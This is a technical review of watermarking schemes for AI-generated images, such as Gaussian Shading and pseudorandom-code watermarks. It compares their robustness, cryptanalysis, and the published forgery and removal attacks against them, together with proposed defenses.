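To detect the watermark, the operator inverts the picture, removes the mask and counts the checks that hold. About half hold in an ordinary picture and noticeably more in a watermarked one. The detector gives more weight to large recovered values, because inversion is less likely to have changed their signs. The code can also carry a message, and Gunn and colleagues recovered up to 2,500 bits from undamaged pictures.

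Quality and diversity stayed close to those of unmarked pictures. Gunn and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It learned to recognise Tree-Ring and fixed-key Gaussian Shading perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new pictures with the group's own watermark.

This watermark is more fragile than Gaussian Shading because one wrong bit is enough to break a check. If a share $q$ of the bits is wrong, counting the deliberate flips, and the errors are independent, a check on three positions holds with probability

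$$\frac{1+(1-2q)^3}{2}.$$

When 86% of the signs are recovered, about 67% of the checks hold, which is easy to distinguish from half. Damaged pictures in Yuwei Chen and colleagues' tests averaged 66% of signs recovered, and at that rate only about 51.5% of the checks hold. A majority vote among 64 copies still works well when 66% of the signs are recovered.

### A header and a message

*Gaussian Shading++* (Yang et al., 2025), from the original team and two new members, combines the two methods. The first two layers of the starting noise serve as a header, and the other two carry the message.

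For each picture, the operator draws a random 32-bit seed and writes it into the header with a pseudorandom code. A hash function combines the seed with a secret key, and the result generates the keystream that encrypts the message. The operator then writes the encrypted message as in Gaussian Shading, but with 32 copies of each of its 256 bits instead of 64. The seed serves as a nonce, but the operator does not need to store it because it is embedded in the picture. An optional digital signature lets outsiders verify the message.

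To read the watermark, the operator inverts the picture with a slower and more accurate method than DDIM inversion, decodes the seed from the header and regenerates the keystream. The copies then go through soft decoding, which weights each vote by its reliability. Yang and colleagues treat the recovered value $z'$ as the original plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2=3/2$. The expected sign of the original is then

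$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{z'}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. The operator reverses the sign wherever the keystream requires it and adds up the results for all copies of a bit. Suppose three copies come out at −0.05, −0.10 and 2.0 after decryption. A plain majority vote goes to the negative side, two to one. Soft decoding turns them into about −0.02, −0.04 and 0.70, so the positive side wins.

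Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on 500 pictures each, at a false positive rate of one in a million. The table gives the share of pictures detected.

| Damage | Gaussian Shading, fixed key | Gunn and colleagues | Gaussian Shading++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
| Brightness | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.974 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.918 |
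| Median filter | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.964 |
| Shrinking and restoring | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

Soft decoding explains little of Gaussian Shading++'s lead over Gunn and colleagues' method. Without soft decoding, Gaussian Shading++ still detected 97.0% of blurred pictures, although bit accuracy fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. The gap between the two methods was wider at a higher guidance scale. At a scale of 3, which Gunn and colleagues used, their method detected 97.6% of blurred pictures and Gaussian Shading++ detected 99.8%. At a scale of 15, the figures were 43% and 78%.

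Yang and colleagues tested the watermarks against neural compression, in which one network compresses a picture and another restores it. Fixed-key Gaussian Shading held up well, while Gaussian Shading++, Gunn and colleagues' method and Tree-Ring all did poorly. The fixed-key version did best because its reader already knows the keystream, whereas the reader in Gaussian Shading++ must derive it from a decoded seed. A single wrong bit in that seed, which was common in this test, produces the wrong keystream and turns the message into random bits, however well its copies have survived. Gunn and colleagues had reported that such networks could not remove their watermark without visibly harming the picture, but they accepted a false positive rate of one in a hundred.

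An operator therefore has to choose between a search that takes a lot of computation and a weaker watermark. Gaussian Shading with fresh nonces should be nearly as robust as the fixed-key version, except that it needs a higher threshold for a match.

### Do the proofs cover the codes in use?

Yang and colleagues argue that the proof by Gunn and colleagues does not cover how operators would use the watermark. The proof for pseudorandom codes assumes a fresh random input for each picture. Gunn and colleagues' input consists of fixed test bits, the message and a random part, so if a customer's message stays the same, only the random part changes between pictures. In Gaussian Shading++, the whole input to the code is random.

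As evidence, Yang and colleagues generated 80,000 arrays of starting noise with each method and tested whether the values were Gaussian. Gunn and colleagues' method passed every test, but with a p-value of 0.07 on two of them. This is weak evidence that its values aren't Gaussian, since truly Gaussian values would score that low about one time in 14, and the two tests measure nearly the same thing.

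Thietke and colleagues, however, state that Gunn and colleagues' scheme meets their definition for many pictures. Gunn and colleagues are more cautious and call the version with messages only "heuristically undetectable". They also acknowledge that their experiments fall outside the proof, because checks on three positions are so short that an attacker could find one by brute force in roughly $16{,}384^2$ steps, or about 270 million. Checks on seven positions would be safer, but the detector then works only on undamaged pictures. Gunn and colleagues advise against using the scheme where secrecy is critical.

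The objection about fixed messages is probably too strong in theory. Adding a fixed string to a random-looking one leaves it random-looking, so the constant parts do no harm if the random part is long enough. But in the tested setup the random part has only 39 bits, and the seed in Gaussian Shading++ has only 32. Pictures with the same seed share a keystream, and with 32 bits the chance that two pictures share a seed passes one half after about 77,000 pictures. The proof for Gaussian Shading++ assumes a seed long enough to make this chance negligible. A longer seed would solve the problem, but would probably make the header more fragile.

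In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attack on the type of code that both methods use. They studied a public-key version, in which anyone may have the key for writing watermarks and only the parity checks are secret. An attacker with the writing key can recover some of the checks and then detect the watermark. For Gunn and colleagues' image watermark this takes fewer than $2^{46}$ operations, whereas cryptographers usually want attacks to require at least $2^{128}$. Some keys also contain statistical irregularities that reveal the watermark, and detection took as few as $2^{22}$ operations, or about four million. An attacker can also work out which bits the operator flipped on purpose and use this to remove the watermark in fewer than $2^{60}$ operations.

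These figures do not apply directly to an operator who keeps the writing key secret, as Gunn and colleagues do, although their own brute-force attack does not need that key. Such attacks do not make the pictures worse. They matter mainly because someone who can detect a watermark can more easily remove or forge it.

Wang and colleagues propose safer parameters and a better way to generate keys, but find that watermarks based on these codes still fall short of 128-bit security. They think the codes could still be practical for images. Christ, Golowich, Gunn and colleagues (2025) propose a new construction of the codes in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*.

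## Forging and removing the watermark

A forger can copy an encrypted Gaussian Shading message into a new picture without decrypting it. Suppose Trudy has a picture that Bob generated. If she can invert it with Alice's model, she recovers starting noise that contains Bob's encrypted message, and any picture she generates from that noise will contain it too. When Alice checks the new picture, she finds Bob's name. The 2024 paper acknowledged this risk and concluded that Alice must keep her model secret.

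### Forging with a different model

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, showed that secrecy is not enough to protect the watermark. Their attacker has one watermarked picture and a public model, the proxy, but no access to the operator's model. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy against four other models: a version of it fine-tuned on anime, the larger SDXL, and PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1, which have a different architecture. They tested Gaussian Shading in its secure form, with a new key and nonce for every picture.

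In one attack, the attacker inverts the victim's picture with the proxy and uses the recovered noise to generate a new picture from any prompt. In the other, the attacker alters an existing picture until the noise the proxy recovers from it resembles the victim's. In one example, Müller and colleagues transferred the watermark from a generated picture of a diving cat to a photograph of the moon landing. The operator would then conclude that the customer who requested the cat picture had also generated the moon landing picture.

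The table shows the share of forgeries that the operator's detector accepted, based on 1,000 pictures per model for new prompts and 100 for existing pictures.

| Operator's model | Gaussian Shading, new prompt | Tree-Ring, new prompt | Gaussian Shading, existing picture | Tree-Ring, existing picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.983 | 0.896 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SDXL | 0.995 | 0.968 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
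| PixArt-Σ | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.656 | 0.128 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Every accepted Gaussian Shading forgery was also traced to the wrong customer among 100,000. When the attacker had several attempts per picture, attacks using new prompts succeeded every time on the first three models and 88% of the time on FLUX.1.

The false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and one in a hundred for Tree-Ring. Tree-Ring was forged less often, even though its looser threshold should make it easier to forge. The difference in forgery rates is largest on FLUX.1, whose starting noise has 16 layers instead of four. Tree-Ring still marks only one layer, while Gaussian Shading fills all 16 and stores 256 copies of each bit.

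### Why the forgery carries over

To test how much forgery depends on similar models, Müller and colleagues tried every pairing of seven models as target and proxy. Closely related versions of Stable Diffusion recovered nearly all of each other's message bits. Forgery also worked well between models that different groups had trained from scratch on different pictures. Success was higher when the two models' encoders compressed pictures in similar ways, but this does not fully explain the results, because forgeries also transferred easily between Mitsua Diffusion One and Common Canvas, whose encoders are quite dissimilar. Another likely reason is that all these networks learn the same task. The best possible noise prediction depends on the training pictures and the amount of noise, whatever the network's design, so well-trained models should make similar predictions.

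The proxy also does not have to be very accurate, because the repetition that helps the watermark survive editing also helps an inexact forgery pass as genuine. To pass the threshold for 100,000 customers, a forgery must match about 71% of the message bits. If errors are independent, a majority vote among 64 copies of each bit reaches that level when 53% to 54% of the signs are correct. With the 256 copies used on FLUX.1, 52% is enough. Real errors cluster, so the true requirement is somewhat higher.

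Fine-tuning a public model did not make it different enough to prevent forgery in Müller and colleagues' tests. Longer fine-tuning made forgery harder, but the effect levelled off while forgeries were still passing the threshold.

Stricter thresholds do not solve the problem either, because forgeries can match as many bits as edited genuine pictures. On the fine-tuned model, the strongest forgeries onto existing pictures matched 99% of the bits on average, enough to pass even a threshold set for a false positive rate of $10^{-64}$, which requires just over 98%. Genuine pictures in the original robustness tests matched about 97% of the bits on average after damage, so that threshold would reject many of them.

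### Damage to the picture, and removal

Forging a watermark onto an existing picture visibly changes the picture. In the strongest version of the attack, the typical pixel error was about 10% of the full brightness range. This overstates the visible damage, because a slightly shifted edge counts as a large error, but small faces and lettering were noticeably degraded. An attacker can protect these details by leaving them unaltered. With a typical error of about 7%, forgery still succeeded at least 99% of the time on the fine-tuned model and SDXL, but only 72% of the time on PixArt-Σ and 26% on FLUX.1.

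Removal works similarly, but the attacker alters a watermarked picture until the proxy recovers noise close to the opposite of the original. This reverses many of the signs that hold the message. Müller and colleagues made the Gaussian Shading watermark undetectable in all 100 test pictures for each of the four models, with typical pixel errors of 7% to 9%. Tree-Ring was harder to remove, but its detection rate eventually fell below 15% on every model.

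Someone who only wants to remove the watermark may not need a proxy. Müller and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading is especially vulnerable to rotation, scaling and cropping, as its position-by-position decryption suggests. Deleting part of a picture does the watermark little harm as long as the rest stays in place, which probably explains why it did well in the original cropping test.

### What fresh keys prevent

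An older attack uses many pictures instead of a second model. In 2024, Pei Yang and colleagues proposed averaging many watermarked pictures, which blurs their contents together and leaves any shared pattern. The attacker can then add this pattern to other pictures or subtract it from marked ones.

Müller and colleagues tested the attack with 5,000 pictures. Against Tree-Ring, forgery succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, and removal left at most 19% of watermarks detectable. The attack also changed the pictures much less than their own attacks did. On FLUX.1, it forged Tree-Ring far more often than the proxy attack did. As few as ten pictures can be enough for a forgery, but the result has visible distortions.

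Averaging produced no successful forgeries of Gaussian Shading and removed no watermarks. With fresh keys and nonces, the signs differ from picture to picture, so averaging cancels them out. Pei Yang and colleagues had reported success, which Müller and colleagues attribute to reuse of the same key and nonce. Fresh keys do not stop an attacker from copying the noise of a single picture, however.

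### Signing the message

Gaussian Shading++ has an optional digital signature that is meant to let outsiders, such as journalists, check pictures themselves. Alice then has to give everyone access to inversion and to all her keys except the signing key, so the watermark is no longer undetectable. Of the 256 message bits, 32 identify the customer and 224 contain the signature. A single wrong bit makes the signature invalid.

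Yang and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and forged 500 new ones with each of five proxies. The table shows how often the forgeries were traced to the victim.

| Proxy model | Without signature | With signature |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.894 | 0.483 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.886 | 0.362 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.941 | 0.832 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (same model) | 0.944 | 0.839 |
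| SDXL | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The signature helps only when the forger's copy of the message contains errors. It certifies the customer's identity but is not tied to the picture's content, so a perfect copy includes a valid signature. Yang and colleagues conclude that operators should protect their model's parameters. This is hard to do while letting the public run inversion, unless Alice offers inversion as an online service.

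The signature also makes attribution much less robust, because ordinary editing causes bit errors too. Adding it reduced the share of blurred pictures traced to the right customer from 97.6% to 15.8%. The share fell from 96.4% to 35.8% for median-filtered pictures and from 97.2% to 72.2% for JPEG-compressed ones. With the signature, 99.4% of unedited pictures were still traced correctly.

### A puzzle about SDXL

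The zeros for SDXL are surprising. Yang and colleagues attribute them to large differences between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1. But Müller and colleagues forged the watermark in 99.5% of pictures in the other direction, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy and SDXL as the target, and found that transfer between models was almost symmetrical.

A more likely explanation is that the header of Gaussian Shading++ uses a fragile pseudorandom code, without which the message is unreadable. Suppose a copy has 59% of its signs right and the errors are independent. A majority vote over the 64 repeats of each message bit recovers about 93% of the bits, but a parity check on three positions holds only 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

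*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. When Stable Diffusion 3 was the proxy for forging pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time against Gaussian Shading but only 11.7% of the time against Gunn and colleagues' watermark, which relies entirely on a pseudorandom code. For the pairing in which Müller and colleagues had forged 99.5% of Gaussian Shading pictures, the success rate against the pseudorandom code was 0.3%. The success rate against the code rose to 97.4% when target and proxy were both Stable Diffusion 2.1. The code's fragility therefore gives some protection, but only when the forger's model differs from the target.

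### Comparing the noise with the original

Lee and colleagues also propose recognising forgeries by the errors in their starting noise. A proxy recovers this noise less accurately than the operator's own model, and its errors are carried into the forged picture. For Gaussian Shading pictures made with SDXL, the average squared error per value was 0.43 when the operator recovered the noise and 1.24 when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was used as the proxy. The average for two unrelated arrays of noise would be 2.

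The operator inverts a suspicious picture to estimate its starting noise, then compares the estimate with the noise used to generate the original picture. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two arrays match in overall direction. The operator also compares how values vary together within small patches, which can reveal local distortions.

Lee and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine picture. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Gaussian Shading with new prompts, cosine similarity scored at least 0.998 when the proxy differed from the target. When the two were the same model, it scored 0.975 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.933 for Stable Diffusion 3. They consider a matching proxy unrealistic, but it is a real possibility for any operator who runs a public model.

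These scores do not show how many forgeries the test would catch at a false alarm rate such as one in a million. Heavy noise and some other damage also make genuine pictures look less like their originals, so the operator could mistake a damaged genuine picture for a forgery. Lee and colleagues prove that genuine and forged pictures become separable as the starting noise gets larger, but the proof assumes that the operator recovers genuine noise almost perfectly. Their measurements show considerable recovery errors even without an attack.

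The comparison also requires the original noise, so Alice must store it or be able to regenerate it. She must also know which picture to compare with. Using a fresh nonce for each picture helps, because a matching nonce then identifies the picture as well as the customer. If Alice had kept the prompt, she could see that Bob had asked for a cat, not the moon landing.

### Tying the watermark to the content

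In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) make the watermark depend on what the picture shows. Their method, ISTS, first generates an unmarked picture and summarises its content with CLIP, a network that represents the meaning of images as lists of numbers. A selector uses this summary to choose where in the Fourier transform to put a Tree-Ring-style pattern and at which denoising step to insert it. The model generates the picture again with the pattern. The detector works out the location and step from the content of the picture it receives. If someone copies the watermark from a picture of a cat to one of a moon landing, the detector will probably look in the wrong place and reject the forgery.

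ISTS uses a two-sided test to counter watermark removal. An ordinary detector flags a picture as watermarked only if the recovered pattern is close to the expected one, so an attacker can evade it by pushing the noise towards its opposite. But a near-perfect opposite is as unlikely to arise by chance as a near-perfect match, so the two-sided test treats either as a sign of a watermark.

The same reasoning applies to Gaussian Shading. An unmarked picture matches about 128 of 256 bits, and matching only 60 is as unlikely as matching 196. Zhu and colleagues found that after Müller and colleagues' removal attack, the AUC for telling Gaussian Shading pictures from ordinary ones was below 0.1. The attacked pictures usually scored lower than unmarked ones, so a two-sided test could detect them.

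Zhu and colleagues report better detection than existing methods across three removal and three forgery attacks, but they assume that the attacker does not know how the watermark works. An attacker who knew about the two-sided test could try to make about half the bits match, rather than as few as possible. ISTS also has to generate each picture twice, and it lacks Gaussian Shading's proof that the watermark leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

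### Undetectable and unremovable

A watermark is unremovable if nobody can erase it without changing the picture too much. Lee and Chang (2026) stress in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that an undetectable watermark is not necessarily unremovable. Customers of a service that marks everything already know that their pictures contain a watermark. With Gaussian Shading or Gunn and colleagues' method, they also know that the message is in the signs of the starting noise, so the boundary between 0 and 1 is at zero. Changes aimed at this boundary damage the watermark more than random noise of the same size.

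In 2025, Lee, Chang and two colleagues proposed hiding the boundary by applying a secret rotation to the whole array of starting noise. Rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so the output does not change, but an attacker no longer knows which changes would flip a bit. They proved that an attacker who sees only watermarked pictures can do no better than add random noise.

That proof does not cover attackers who can query a detector. Google already lets the public check for its SynthID watermark and has announced an interface for automated checks. Lee and Chang show that an attacker can reconstruct the secret rotation from a batch of queries. The operator uses the same rotation for all pictures, so recovering it once exposes every picture.

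Their new scheme gives every picture its own transformation, generated from a fresh nonce. A second, permanent transformation hides the nonce inside the starting noise, so the operator can recover it without storing it. Lee and Chang prove that for any efficient attacker who changes the starting noise by at most $\sigma$,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker succeeds with }\sigma]-\Pr[\text{random noise succeeds with }\sqrt{2}\,\sigma]\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

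where $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. A clever attacker thus gains at most as much as someone who adds random noise about 41% larger. They also prove that the factor $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be improved for this scheme. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the scheme preserved picture quality and withstood common edits and an attack designed for undetectable watermarks.

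The guarantee covers attackers who submit all their queries at once. Lee and Chang consider this restriction realistic because detection services limit each account's queries, and a fixed batch is easy to spread over many accounts. The proof does not cover attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers.

The bound also measures changes to the starting noise rather than visible changes to the picture. A small rotation can leave a picture looking almost the same but change the recovered noise so much that random noise of equal size would erase the watermark too. The bound guarantees nothing in that case. The proof does not cover forgery either. The detector reads all its inputs, including the nonce, from the recovered noise, so a sufficiently accurate copy of that noise would still pass as genuine.
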